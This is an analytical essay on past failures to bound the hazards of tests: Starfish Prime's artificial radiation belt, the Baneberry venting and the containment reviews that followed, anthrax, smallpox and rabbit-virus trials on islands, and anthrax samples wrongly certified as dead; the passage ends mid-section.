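The first unexpected damage was electrical. Gamma rays from the bomb struck the air 20 to 40 kilometres up and knocked electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bent their paths all at once, so a huge area of sky emitted a radio pulse lasting less than a millionth of a second. The pulse can reach anything within the bomb's line of sight, which extended far because Starfish exploded at high altitude. Gombosi, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Anthropogenic Space Weather*, describe this electromagnetic pulse as an unexpected effect of the high-altitude tests.

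The damage in Hawaii, well outside the safety area, was limited. Some street lighting circuits on Oahu went out briefly, a microwave relay station on Kauai probably failed, and some radio receivers and scientific instruments lost components. Radio and television repairs did not noticeably increase. John Malik, who wrote this part of Hoerlin's report, warned that the transistor circuits then replacing vacuum tubes would be more vulnerable.

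The electrons took longer to attract attention. Within ten minutes of the explosion they had drifted around the Earth, and their radio emissions reappeared over the central Pacific. Yet the N.Z. Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known* reported that scientists in Honolulu were inclined to doubt, the day after the explosion, that the bomb had measurably affected the belt. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the analysis to take at least two weeks.

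Satellites began to fail before the scientists agreed on what had happened:

- Ariel, a joint American and British research satellite less than three months old, worked only intermittently from about four days after the explosion.
- Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August.
- Traac, a research satellite built at Johns Hopkins University, fell silent about five weeks after the test.
- Telstar, the first privately financed communications satellite, went into orbit on 10 July, the day after the explosion. It later developed a fault, which its operators got around by switching to backup circuits, and it transmitted until February 1963.

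Ariel was about 4,600 miles from Johnston Island when the bomb exploded, and Telstar was on the ground in Florida. No safety area on the map could have protected a satellite launched into the radiation belt afterwards.

The teams running the damaged satellites pooled their readings to map the belt. Pieper, one of the experimenters, explained that they could even use the deterioration of the solar cells as a measurement of the total radiation. In the heart of the belt, about a billion electrons a second crossed each square centimetre. Four months after the test, a heavily shielded detector recorded a peak of 30 rads an hour, where the earlier maximum in almost the same place had been 0.15. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.)

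People in orbit would also have been at risk. Hoerlin calculated that an astronaut circling at 435 kilometres a week after the test, behind about four millimetres of aluminium, could have received 50 rads in a single 90-minute orbit. NASA's recommended limit for the eyes was 27 rads a year. Doubling the shielding would have cut the dose to about 5 rads an orbit.

The belt also lasted far longer than "hours or days". Van Allen's measurements showed that 15% of the trapped electrons remained after five and a half months and 10% after a year. Scientists kept misjudging the belt's lifetime even after they had data. In the summer of 1962, *Time* magazine reported that the belt would be almost undetectable by the end of a year. *Carl E. McIlwain comments on nuclear test ban* (UC San Diego, October 1963) reported the physicist's view that the effects of the 1962 high-altitude tests would last two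 or three decades. Hoerlin later put the decay time in the main belt at between about three months and several years. McIlwain attributed the uncertainty to the lack of a reliable baseline, because nobody had a precise picture of the natural belts before the 1962 tests.

### Why the forecast was wrong

The reviewers could have found the error about intensity with simple arithmetic. Starfish had roughly a thousand times the yield of an Argus bomb. If the Earth's magnetic field trapped a similar share of the electrons, the new belt would hold about a thousand times as many. The share was in fact similar, at about 5% for Starfish and an estimated 2% to 27% for Argus, depending on the electrons' energy. The Starfish belt was one thousand to ten thousand times as intense as the Argus belts, according to Hoerlin's comparisons. Scaling by yield is crude, because only the fission part of a hydrogen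 bomb supplies these electrons and the belts filled different volumes. Even so, it does not support the claim that the intensity "should not be large".

The reviewers expected a thin shell of electrons, apparently because they assumed that the debris would stay close to the field lines on which it started, as it had in Argus. Instead, jets of debris shot straight across the field lines and reached 2,000 kilometres within about three minutes, releasing electrons into many shells.

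The belt's lifetime was harder to forecast because the 1958 evidence was misleading. The Argus electrons were trapped on field lines that cross the equator about two Earth radii from the Earth's centre. Johnston Island is much nearer the magnetic equator, so the densest part of the Starfish belt was further in, at 1.2 to 1.4 radii. Stassinopoulos, comparing Starfish with later Soviet tests, found that electrons survive for years on the inner field lines but only for weeks or months further out, though he cautioned against firm conclusions from so few explosions. Teak's electrons were also on inner field lines, but many were probably low enough for the atmosphere to remove them quickly. The artificial belts from both sets of 1958 tests therefore faded fast, but for different reasons, neither of which applied to Starfish. A kiloton bomb at the same height above Johnston Island could have revealed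 the true lifetime with about a thousandth of the radiation.

The reviewers also gave a best estimate when they needed an upper bound. They knew the yield, so they could calculate how many electrons the debris would give off. To bound the harm, they could have assumed that Earth's magnetic field would trap all of those electrons and hold them indefinitely. This would have overstated the number trapped by a factor of about 20, but it would have alerted satellite operators to the danger without requiring any theory of how the debris jets behave or how radiation belts decay. A larger allowance for error in the yield would have helped little, because they already had the yield right.

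After the test, James Webb, the head of NASA, persuaded Kennedy's science adviser to keep later nuclear explosions at lower altitudes. As a result, Uracca, a small explosion planned for 1,300 kilometres, was cancelled. Hoerlin thought the decision "highly emotional", because Uracca would have added less than 1% to the belt. His figure may be right, but official experts had expected the Starfish belt to be weak and brief, and it had just disabled two or three satellites. Hoerlin found no lasting belts from three of the remaining American tests that year, all lower and smaller than Starfish.

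## Baneberry, 1970, and the review of underground tests that followed

A year after Starfish Prime, the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests could continue only if no radioactive debris crossed the country's borders, so bounding a test's effects now depended mainly on the rock above the bomb.

On 18 December 1970, the rock at the Nevada Test Site, 65 miles north-west of Las Vegas, failed to contain a 10-kiloton underground nuclear test called Baneberry. Monitors tracked the radioactive cloud as far as the Canadian border. The government then changed how it reviewed tests, and over the next 18 years more than 200 tests together released less than a hundredth as much radioactivity as Baneberry. These figures come from *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment,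 a research agency of the US Congress.

### How burial contains an explosion

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and leaves a cavity full of hot gas, mostly steam. The shock pushes the surrounding rock outward. When the rock springs back, it presses tightly around the cavity and forms a shell that engineers call a containment cage. This shell closes cracks and stops new ones from opening. Gas that gets past it soaks into pores in the rock, and the weight of the ground above keeps cracks from spreading far. Crews also fill the hole through which they lowered the bomb. Later the cavity usually collapses, and cold rubble falls in and condenses the steam that was driving the gas outward.

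The rock does not have to be strong, and many explosions in loose sediment have stayed contained. But an extremely weak material cannot support a cage. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the chapter of the agency's study that explains this, gives water-saturated clay as an example.

American scientists learned to contain underground explosions before they understood why their methods worked. Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in September 1957, was the first they designed to stay completely underground, and it did. Early explanations did little more than propose a "mystical magical membrane", and developing a physical theory took more than a decade of further testing.

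Planners used the Rainier test to derive a rule for how deep to bury a bomb of a given yield. The next few tests went deeper than the rule required, because tunnels were easier to dig lower in the mountain, so their success did not show that the rule was safe. Blanca, in October 1958, was the first test at exactly the required depth, and it vented to the surface. The planners then added a few hundred feet to the required depth.

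### What went wrong at Baneberry

Baneberry exploded 278 metres underground. Everything seemed normal for about three and a half minutes, then radioactive gas began to escape about 90 metres from the hole, through an opening that quickly lengthened into a fissure. Pawloski (2012), in *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation*, reconstructed the sequence from test records at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that sponsored the test. Aerial photographs indicate that the fissure had formed within two seconds of the explosion, long before gas escaped.

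In earlier accidents, the collapse of the ground above the cavity had reduced or stopped the leak. Baneberry's cavity collapsed as expected after 16.5 minutes, but gas kept escaping, apparently because much of its route lay outside the collapsed ground. Steam poured out for about two hours, and vapour drifted from the fissure for nearly a day.

The designers had paid close attention to a different pathway, a pipe that ran from near the bomb to the surface and had fast-closing barriers inside it. They had chosen the site partly because sound travelled quickly through the rock just above the bomb, which would help the pipe close. Data collected soon after the test showed that neither the pipe nor the filling around it had contributed to the leak. But the rock just above the bomb also held a lot of clay and water.

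The drilling crew had already run into the clay. Below 213 metres the hole kept crumbling, and they had to cement and redrill it at least eight times. Crews had had similar trouble with three instrument holes around the site, left over from a 1966 test. Pawloski noted that such difficulties were not unique at the test site, which may explain why nobody treated them as a reason to stop. The planners had evidence of clay but had not worked out what it meant for containment. They also did not know about a nearby fault, a large crack along which the rock had shifted. It was so close to the bomb that the cavity grew about three-quarters of the way to it.

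#### Competing explanations

The exact cause remained uncertain for years. According to Pawloski, the Atomic Energy Commission concluded in 1971 that unusually wet ground at shallow depth had let the explosion transfer more energy than normal into the rock. Terhune, Glenn and colleagues (1979) used calculations to reconstruct the events that "very likely" produced the vent. According to the account based on such modelling, the wet clay was probably too weak for a good containment cage to form. A buried slope of hard rock reflected and strengthened the shock, and the explosion opened a path through the faults to shattered ground near the surface.

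The Office of Technology Assessment listed the same three features (clay, a hard slope and a fault) but called the exact cause a mystery. A later Livermore summary, *Three-dimensional Simulation of the Baneberry Nuclear Event*, stressed how complex the geology was and noted that the earlier reconstructions had used only one or two dimensions.

Every one of these features except the weak clay had been present at tests that stayed contained, including some with larger yields at greater depths. Two or more had occasionally occurred together without a leak, but at Baneberry all of them were present, and closer to the surface than usual. A reviewer who checked each feature against past experience could have approved all but the clay and missed the danger of the combination.

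#### The release

Baneberry released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, adjusted to 12 hours after the explosion because fresh fallout decays fast. On the same basis, a one-kiloton explosion above ground releases about 10 million curies. Baneberry's yield was 10 kilotons, so roughly 7% of the radioactivity it produced reached the air.

The cloud exposed workers at the site, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Baneberry Summary Report* covers radiation measurements for them and for people outside the boundary. By the next morning radioactivity had reached Salt Lake City, more than 300 miles away. Koranda, Phelps and colleagues (1971) studied the radioactivity there in *Radioecological Studies Related to the BANEBERRY Event*. They worked for Livermore and collaborated with the University of Utah, whose air samplers were still in place because a routine six-week survey had ended only a week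 earlier.

The main danger was radioactive iodine, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Koranda and colleagues estimated that an infant at Draper, near Salt Lake City, received a thyroid dose of 0.0065 to 0.012 rad from milk. The dose was low largely because the cows were eating stored feed in December. If they had been on fresh pasture, the same cloud would have given the infant about 1.3 rad in dry weather, and up to 100 rad if rain or snow had washed the iodine down. The harm from a failure of this size could therefore have varied about ten-thousandfold with season and weather.

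The commission stopped testing for about six months while it investigated. The Office of Technology Assessment put the halt at seven months, but its list includes a test on 29 June 1971, and Pawloski also dates the resumption to June.

### Reviewing the ground and the plan

Baneberry had passed through a review system that included a Test Evaluation Panel. The commission reorganised the panel, added members who knew more about rock and groundwater, and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel. The reorganised panel first met in March 1971.

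Before drilling, the US Geological Survey examined the proposed location for faults, clay, water, hard rock that might reflect the shock, and minerals that could produce gas. After drilling, the sponsoring laboratory analysed samples from the hole, and the Survey checked the laboratory's interpretation. About one drill hole in 25 and one tunnel in 15 proved unsuitable for the planned test, though a rejected hole could often be used for a smaller bomb.

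The panel then judged the whole containment plan. It had a chairman and up to 11 members, six of them representing the two weapons laboratories (Livermore and Los Alamos), Sandia National Laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. The rest were outside specialists. Its rules told members to ignore cost, schedule and the purpose of the test. They did not vote. Each member gave an individual opinion and put the plan in one of four categories:

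- A: high confidence in containment.
- B: less confidence, but still adequate.
- C: some doubt.
- Unable to categorise.

Success meant that normal monitoring equipment detected no radioactivity outside the test site and that no unexpected release occurred inside it.

The panel advised the manager of the government's Nevada operations, who decided whether to request authority to detonate, but it could not forbid a test. Every member's statement went into the permanent record of the request. In practice, one member's doubt seems to have been enough to stop a plan. By 1989 no manager had submitted a request that included a single C rating, though one test in 1984 went forward with a rating of "unable to categorise".

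The panel was less independent than its rules suggest. The same manager appointed the chairman and approved the members, and several seats belonged to organisations that sponsored tests. But the weapons laboratories had reason to be strict with each other, because a leak from one laboratory's test could stop everyone's testing, as Baneberry had.

### Planning for the rock to fail

However confident the panel was, the test organisers assumed that radioactive material might escape. They would fire only when the wind and the population downwind allowed them to protect the public from a release.

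Weather forecasters mapped the fallout that a sudden, massive venting would produce. The Environmental Protection Agency defined an area, extending roughly 125 miles from the control point, where it could move people indoors or evacuate them, replace contaminated milk and bring in feed for livestock. If the predicted yearly dose beyond this area exceeded 0.17 roentgen, the organisers had to postpone the test. Inside the area the limit was 0.5 roentgen, but the agency's monitors had to be in place at the ranches, mines and towns under the predicted path. The organisers also needed at least three hours of daylight to track a cloud. Bad weather delayed about a third of all tests, once by 16 days.

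The forecasters used Pike as their model of an accident, although Baneberry had the larger release. Pike was a small 1964 test that vented for just over a minute, starting 10 to 15 seconds after the explosion. It was the worse case for people downwind because Baneberry leaked so slowly that much of what came out was gas that does not settle on the ground.

This second line of defence could tolerate large errors in the predicted size of a release. The forecasters calculated that a release ten times the expected size would carry a given dose only about twice as far. A town at one and a half times the predicted distance could still get an excessive dose, but monitors and evacuation teams would already be working nearby. The evacuation plan also did not depend on the geologists being right, so it gave Nevada an independent second safeguard, which Castle Bravo had lacked.

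#### The final decision

Officials held their last reviews a week before, the day before and on the morning of the test. The day before, they checked whether crews had built the barriers in the approved plan, for example by reading temperature sensors to see whether the plugs in the hole had hardened. That night they cleared non-essential staff from the surrounding area.

The test controller made the final decision, with advice from an EPA radiation scientist, a meteorologist, a doctor and a scientist from the sponsoring laboratory. Because the panel had already judged the rock and the design, the controller could concentrate on that day's winds and whether the monitors were in place. If the test was delayed, the officials repeated the relevant meetings.

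### The record to 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment counted every release, however small, including deliberate ones and those from tests the government had never announced. From 1971 to 1988, radioactive material from 126 tests reached the air. In more than half of these tests, small amounts escaped when crews drilled back to collect samples or sealed the holes afterwards. The releases totaled about 54,000 curies, and Baneberry alone had released 124 times as much.

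Someone standing at the most contaminated point on the site boundary during every underground test after Baneberry would have received a total dose equal to 32 extra minutes of natural background radiation.

Only four of the tests counted as containment failures. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* includes the panel's ratings of each one beforehand:

| Test | Year | Release (curies) | Panel's ratings | Detected off site |
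|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor | 1971 | 360 | six in the top category | no |
| Diagonal Line | 1971 | 6,800 | all A except one B | yes |
| Riola | 1980 | 3,100 | eight A | yes |
| Agrini | 1984 | 690 | seven A, two B | no |

The largest later release, from Diagonal Line, was about a thousandth of Baneberry's. The panel had expected gas to seep out some time after that test but thought the amount would be too small to detect off site, and officials went ahead because they judged the test worth the risk. Riola was moved to a new location after the panel refused to approve the first.

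The panel's definition of containment failure leaves out the largest release of the period because operators chose when to release it. In 1986 a tunnel test called Mighty Oak broke through two of its three nested containment systems and destroyed equipment worth $32 million, but the third system held. Over the following weeks, operators vented 36,000 curies from the tunnel when the weather was favourable. The test accounted for two-thirds of all the radioactivity released after Baneberry.

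### What the study criticised

The study's sharpest technical criticism was that the panel's categories relied on "adequate" confidence, which nobody had defined. It could have meant one chance of failure in 100 or one in a million. The analysts argued that choosing a figure would mean weighing the value of testing against the harm from a leak.

Four of more than 200 tests failed, a rate of slightly under 2%. Nearly all of those tests had only A and B ratings, so high or adequate confidence corresponded to about that failure rate. The tests that failed also had mostly A ratings, so the categories were of little use for predicting which approved test would leak. They may have been more useful for screening out bad plans, but this is unknown because the rejected plans were never carried out.

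The analysts also criticised the secrecy. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons programme, did not announce every test, and it announced a late leak only if it expected instruments outside the site to detect it. The EPA, which was responsible for protecting the public, attended each explosion but relied on the department to report later leaks. Riola in 1980 and Glencoe in 1986 both had tiny releases that the department wrongly predicted would be undetectable off site, so the EPA learned of them late. Riola's leak began in the evening, and the EPA did not hear of it for 12 and a half hours.

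The Office recommended announcing all tests, or at least those that released radioactive material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Effluents Released from U.S. Continental Tests 1961 Through 1992* (1996) added the releases from previously unannounced tests to an earlier public list.

Despite these complaints, the study called the chance of an accidental release "as remote as possible" and identified no remaining improvements. The test record alone cannot support that conclusion. Suppose every test had the same chance *p* of a massive venting like Baneberry. The chance of seeing none in 200 tests would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. A clean run of 200 tests therefore rules out a rate of one massive venting in 20 tests, but not one in 100. Confidence in a much lower rate has to come from the physics and the barriers.

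### Why containment improved

Containment improved greatly after Baneberry. Besides Baneberry and the three biggest releases of 1962, the study lists 26 releases from underground tests between 1958 and 1970. These averaged nearly 150,000 curies each, almost three times the total released over the next 18 years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because testers made little attempt to contain some of the earliest tests.

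A treaty limit of 150 kilotons from 1974 onwards reduced the size of the worst possible accident but probably did little to prevent leaks. All three drill-hole tests that failed after Baneberry had yields below 20 kilotons, and Riola produced only a small fraction of its expected yield. Larger explosions are more likely to form a good containment cage and to make the ground collapse afterwards. The planners sensibly buried each bomb deep enough for the largest yield they thought it could produce, but a yield that was too small made some kinds of leak more likely.

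Repetition probably mattered most. By 1989, crews had set off more than 600 underground explosions at the test site, and they were still firing about a dozen a year. They usually worked in the same few areas and adapted filling plans that had succeeded before. Steam and rock behaved the same way from one Nevada test to the next, so a lesson from one hole usually applied to another. After Diagonal Line, for instance, planners stopped using the part of the site where carbonate rock had probably produced the gas that drove the leak. Reviewers of AI evaluations, by contrast, face a new source of risk with each new model.

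The testers could learn these lessons because they took measurements even when nothing reached the surface. Radiation detectors in the filled holes showed how far gas had risen, and in about half the drill-hole tests it never passed the first plug. From outside, a test in which gas passed several plugs would have looked just as successful as one in which it passed none. Castle Bravo's planners had no comparable measurements from Ivy Mike.

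The panel's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of experience, because both grew together. The refusal of Riola's first site shows that the panel's objections had consequences. At its meetings, rival laboratories regularly argued about each other's methods, which, according to the study, led to general improvements in containment design. The testers also had a reason of their own to listen, since a leak inside a tunnel could destroy their equipment and the data they had fired the bomb to collect.

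Experience was less useful for predicting kinds of accident that had not happened before. In February 1984 the ground above a tunnel test called Midas Myth collapsed three hours after the explosion, injuring people at the surface, one of whom later died of complications. No radioactivity escaped, and the panel had given the test nine ratings, all of them A. Drill-hole tests at the same depth and yield had sometimes produced craters, and investigators concluded that the planners should have expected one. But no tunnel test had produced a crater before, so nobody had analysed the possibility.

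## Island trials of biological agents: Gruinard, Vozrozhdeniya and Wardang

Radioactive fallout weakens from the moment it forms, but living organisms can multiply after their release. How easily a contagious disease spreads can matter more than how much of it was released. An outbreak dies out, even after a large release, if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. If each leads to more than one, a single infected animal beyond the barrier can eventually cause as much disease as a thousand.

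Few land animals can cross several kilometres of sea, which makes islands appealing sites for testing biological agents. Britain tested anthrax on Gruinard in Scotland, the Soviet Union tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniya in the Aral Sea, and Australia tested a rabbit virus on Wardang. Disease later appeared on the mainland in all three cases, although the Soviet outbreak may not have come from the island.

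### Gruinard, 1942 and 1943

Gruinard lies about a kilometre off the Scottish coast. In 1942 and 1943, scientists from Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological weapons establishment, exposed tethered sheep there to airborne anthrax. The bacteria can survive in soil for decades as spores, which are tough, dormant cells. Anthrax rarely passes directly between living animals, but a carcass can contaminate the ground and infect animals that graze there later.

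The planners assumed that any spores blown off the island would fall harmlessly into the sea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Anthrax' Island*. But the outbreak on the mainland probably began with a carcass. Drawing on government files, Willis (2012), in *More on 2012 anniversaries*, describes how the team covered the dead sheep with earth and then used explosives to bury them under rock. By local accounts, the blast threw one carcass too far out. At least three sheep washed up on the mainland in September 1942, and two of them drifted out to sea again. The following February, a heifer on the mainland died of suspected anthrax.

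Decades later, a British defence minister said that seven cattle, two horses, three cats and between 30 and 50 sheep had died nearby from September 1942 to March 1943. The Ministry of Agriculture attributed only two of those deaths to anthrax. In 1968 the government told Parliament that three cases, all in cattle in 1943, could reasonably be attributed to Gruinard (Hansard, 1968). The two counts agree if the third case was a heifer that died in September 1943, after the first count ended.

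Officials hid the cause. A security officer suggested telling people that the carcass had come from a Greek ship, and Paul Fildes, who led the trials, called this an "ingenious solution". Farmers who believed the story had no reason to watch for more carcasses from Gruinard.

The wind may have carried anthrax ashore too. In 1981 protesters left soil containing anthrax at Porton Down and later suggested that it came from the mainland. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, obtained a confidential memo written afterwards by Rex Watson, the head of Porton Down. Watson wrote that at least one test had gone ahead with the wind "at the limit of safety", so one or more clouds might have crossed the coast. He doubted that any contamination would be a significant hazard. Another official warned against disturbing the "sleeping dog" and said that sampling the area would be extraordinarily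 expensive. The ministry is not known to have tested the two headlands that Watson named, so nobody can say whether the wind limit was strict enough.

#### How long the contamination lasted

The earliest estimate that Willis reports dates from June 1945, nearly two years after the last trial, when Fildes said Gruinard would be unfit for normal use for at least 30 years. A few weeks earlier, he had written that he had "no idea how to clean the island up". His minimum proved correct, but people living nearby needed to know the maximum.

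Government scientists sampled Gruinard's soil every year from 1948 to 1968. In 1968 a defence minister told Parliament that it was "not possible to estimate how long the contamination will last", according to Hansard. Discover's *Base X* reports that the surveys suggested the island would remain heavily contaminated until at least 2050.

Manchee, Broster and colleagues (1994) reported in *Formaldehyde solution effectively inactivates spores of Bacillus anthracis* that the spores on Gruinard lay largely in the top 8 centimetres of soil across 2.6 of the island's 211 hectares (about 1%). But according to an earlier report, the surrounding ground might hold spores at levels too low to detect, perhaps with a few dangerous patches. Closing the whole island was therefore a reasonable precaution.

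In 1986 the government had the affected ground on Gruinard treated with formaldehyde in seawater. A farmer then grazed 40 sheep on the island for several months without ill effects, and the former owner's heirs bought it back in 1990 for £500. The Ministry of Defence agreed to do further work, if necessary, for 150 years after the sale.

### When a ship enters the danger area

The sea kept livestock away from Gruinard, but at other trials boats could enter the danger area. In September 1952 British scientists were testing plague bacteria off the Isle of Lewis when a trawler, the Carella, came round a headland. The captain of the test ship saw it at 7:01 p.m. and ordered the release a minute later, thinking he had 15 minutes to turn the trawler away. The trawler did not respond to his signals and sailed through the area. The authorities did not tell the crew of the danger but secretly watched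 them for illness for three weeks, and apparently found none. Willis reports that the organisers moved their control post for the next year's trials to a position with a clearer view to the north.

### Vozrozhdeniya and the Aralsk outbreak, 1971

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan on the northern shore of the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill and three died. The Soviet military ran a biological weapons test site on Vozrozhdeniya, an island further south. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas of the Monterey Institute of International Studies published a translation of the Soviet investigators' report.

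The first patient was a young fisheries scientist who had just returned from a voyage on the research ship Lev Berg. The Soviet investigators thought she had probably caught smallpox at one of the ship's ports of call. But Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the Soviet Union's chief public health doctor, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that the ship had come within 15 kilometres of Vozrozhdeniya, although vessels had to stay at least 40 kilometres away. He said a smallpox test had infected her while she was on deck collecting plankton.

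If Burgasov was right, the 40-kilometre limit may have been wide enough for how far the virus could drift. It failed because a ship crossed it and then carried an infected person home, which a limit based on drift did not protect against.

The physician Alan Zelicoff, who analysed the outbreak for the 2002 publication, favoured a weapons test as the explanation. The woman later said that she had not gone ashore, and the investigators had found no outbreak in the ports that could have infected her. The Soviet Union had also eliminated endemic smallpox decades earlier.

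But Burgasov was speaking 30 years after the event, and he wrongly said that everyone the woman infected had died. No public record of the test confirms his account. Smallpox was still circulating in neighbouring Afghanistan, so a traveller could have brought it to one of the ports without doctors noticing. For the test to have been the source, the virus would have had to remain infectious while drifting 15 kilometres through summer air, and no other case from the ship is known. A weapons test is a credible explanation, but the evidence does not rule out an ordinary imported infection.

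Doctors ended the smallpox outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination. These measures would have worked whether the virus came from the island or a port, so they were a second safeguard that did not depend on the sea to contain it. They were possible because smallpox infects only people, produces an obvious rash and had an effective vaccine, whereas nobody could have vaccinated Australia's wild rabbits.

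### Wardang, 1995

European rabbits have been a major pest in Australia since the nineteenth century. After outbreaks of a new and highly lethal rabbit disease in China and Europe, governments in Australia and New Zealand investigated in stages whether its virus could control the rabbits. In 1991 scientists brought the virus into a high-security laboratory, where they found it killed rabbits but caused no disease in dozens of other species. The second stage was a field trial on Wardang Island, about 4 kilometres off South Australia. CSIRO, the national research agency that ran the trial, says the third stage, nationwide release, was due in 1998.

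#### The safeguards

The Wardang Island trial of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus began in March 1995, with fences and quarantine measures adding to the barrier of the sea. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002) describes an enclosure of about 50 hectares behind an electrified fence, with smaller double-fenced sites inside. Staff changed clothes and disinfected their boots as they crossed the fences, and they kept a 300-metre-wide strip around the enclosure free of rabbits. They infected only a few animals at a time, used radio collars to find those that died underground, and removed every carcass within a day of confirming the death.

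The trial's designers had also taken precautions against insects. They treated rabbits and burrows with insecticide, controlled mosquitoes in the swamps and set traps for flies. O'Brien and Thomas (1998) note in *Rabbit calicivirus* that German researchers had published evidence in 1991 that flies could transmit the disease. The designers therefore knew about the route by which the virus probably escaped, but their precautions were too weak to block it.

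#### A warning in July

Staff kept healthy rabbits in other sites within the enclosure to detect leaks. On 1 July the virus appeared in one of these sentinel sites. Staff suspected that a scavenging raven had carried it there, so they killed the rabbits in the affected sites and paused the experiments. After taking more precautions against scavengers, they ran another experiment in mid-August, and the virus stayed within the intended sites.

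This success gave only limited reassurance, because staff had not established that a raven caused the July leak and August was still winter, when there were fewer flies. The next experiment began on 13 September. Warm weather arrived a few days later, insects became more active, and the virus spread to two sentinel sites. On 29 September staff found an infected rabbit dead outside the enclosure.

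They poisoned rabbits and destroyed burrows in the area, but they were already several days behind the virus. Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, used estimated arrival dates to retrace its movements:

| Place | Estimated arrival of the virus | First dead rabbits found |
|---|---|---|
| Wardang, outside the enclosure | 24 September | 29 September |
| Point Pearce, on the mainland about 5 km away | about 1 October | 12 October |
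| Yunta and Gum Creek, more than 300 km away | between 12 and 22 October | 25 and 26 October |

The virus reached the mainland about two days after staff found the first dead rabbit outside the enclosure. South Australia had a plan for such an escape, Operation Garter. Officials began killing rabbits at Point Pearce after the virus was found there on 12 October, but by then it had been on the mainland for 11 days and may already have reached the inland sites. The authorities gave up trying to stop it in early November.

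#### The evidence for insects

The best physical evidence comes from blowflies that staff trapped just outside the enclosure on 24 September, five days before they found the dead rabbit. The flies tested positive for the virus, according to Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), which summarises CSIRO's investigation. The test could not distinguish live from inactivated virus. But later laboratory work found the virus in flies for up to nine days after they had fed on infected liver, and fresh fly droppings could infect rabbits, so a fly could evidently carry the infection across a fence and a strip of empty ground.

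The evidence that flies carried the virus across the sea is weaker. Scientists modelled the paths of windborne insects leaving Wardang between 12 and 14 October and found that they matched the later outbreaks on the mainland. On the revised dates, however, the virus had reached Point Pearce almost two weeks before those winds, so they could explain its jump to Yunta but not its first crossing. The genetic evidence also suggests more than one crossing, because the virus from Yunta was identical to samples from Wardang, while the virus from Point Pearce differed slightly.

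CSIRO's investigation ruled out accidental spread by staff into the sentinel sites and considered birds unlikely carriers. The agency was investigating a failure of its own quarantine, so these conclusions deserve some caution. Farmers later moved infected carcasses around the mainland, but that cannot explain outbreaks in uninhabited country. The virus also reached Spilsby, an uninhabited island about 20 kilometres off the coast, by 11 November.

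Insects are therefore the most likely carriers, although O'Brien and Thomas, who worked for a government research bureau, wrote that nobody had conclusively established how the virus escaped. The species of insect is less certain. CSIRO's *Myxomatosis to control rabbits* names bushflies or mosquitoes as the most likely carriers, but the bushflies trapped outside the enclosure on 24 September tested negative.

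#### Why the trial underestimated the virus

On the island, staff infected 14 rabbits, and those rabbits and their contacts passed the virus to only 13 more. That is about half a new case for each of the 27 infected animals, and an outbreak that continued at this rate would soon die out. Cooke and Fenner took the result to mean that the virus spread rather poorly when rabbits had to catch it from each other or from brief contact with carcasses.

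The quarantine helped keep the number low. Staff removed carcasses quickly, killed insects and ended each experiment after about three weeks. Because they were trying to stop flies from spreading the disease, they could not measure how far flies would otherwise spread it. A more realistic trial would have left carcasses exposed to flies, which would have made an escape more likely.

On the mainland the virus advanced more than 50 kilometres a week in spring and autumn. In south-eastern Spain, the same disease had spread at about 15 kilometres a month, less than a tenth as fast. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) found that the virus later crossed Queensland at 91 kilometres a month or more. A planner who relied on the Spanish figure would have expected much more time to contain an outbreak.

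#### How the second stage became the release

The second stage at Wardang involved only a few infected rabbits, which made an escape less likely. But a single escape could still start the same continental epidemic as the planned release.

The virus cut rabbit numbers across Australia by about 60%, according to Schwensow and colleagues, as its sponsors had hoped. The escape also virtually shut down the rabbit meat industry. By the time the government asked the public about releasing the virus, it had already escaped. Of the 472 submissions, 78% were in favour. A speaker in CSIRO's account said that without the escape there would have been a much bigger discussion, which "was just left behind". Australian governments approved the release in September 1996, and some official releases took place where the virus was already well established.

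New Zealand had helped pay for the research, but in July 1997 its government decided not to introduce the virus. The disease appeared on a farm there in August. *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015) reports the allegation that a farmer had smuggled the virus from Australia. Other farmers were soon spreading it deliberately, and in September the government made this legal.

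## Anthrax samples wrongly certified as dead, 2014 and 2015

Laboratories often kill dangerous bacteria before studying them further. Dead anthrax keeps the outer structure that detectors and diagnostic tests respond to, and researchers can handle it outside a high-containment laboratory. Once a sample leaves high containment, the killing treatment is the main protection for whoever opens the tube. Nobody can see whether the treatment has worked, so staff usually try to grow bacteria from a portion of the sample. If nothing grows, they consider the whole sample dead.

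In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax in this way. In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Dugway had been shipping live spores for more than a decade. Staff in both places had checked their samples and found nothing alive. Neither case led to any known infections.

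### The stuck door at CDC

Staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta wanted to know whether a new instrument could identify anthrax faster than the usual methods. *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (CDC, 2014) describes how they tried to kill the anthrax with a chemical treatment that colleagues had used successfully on another bacterium, Brucella. But Brucella does not form spores, and anthrax spores are much harder to kill. A 2012 paper had already concluded that the method did not sterilise anthrax, but the staff had not searched the literature well enough to find it.

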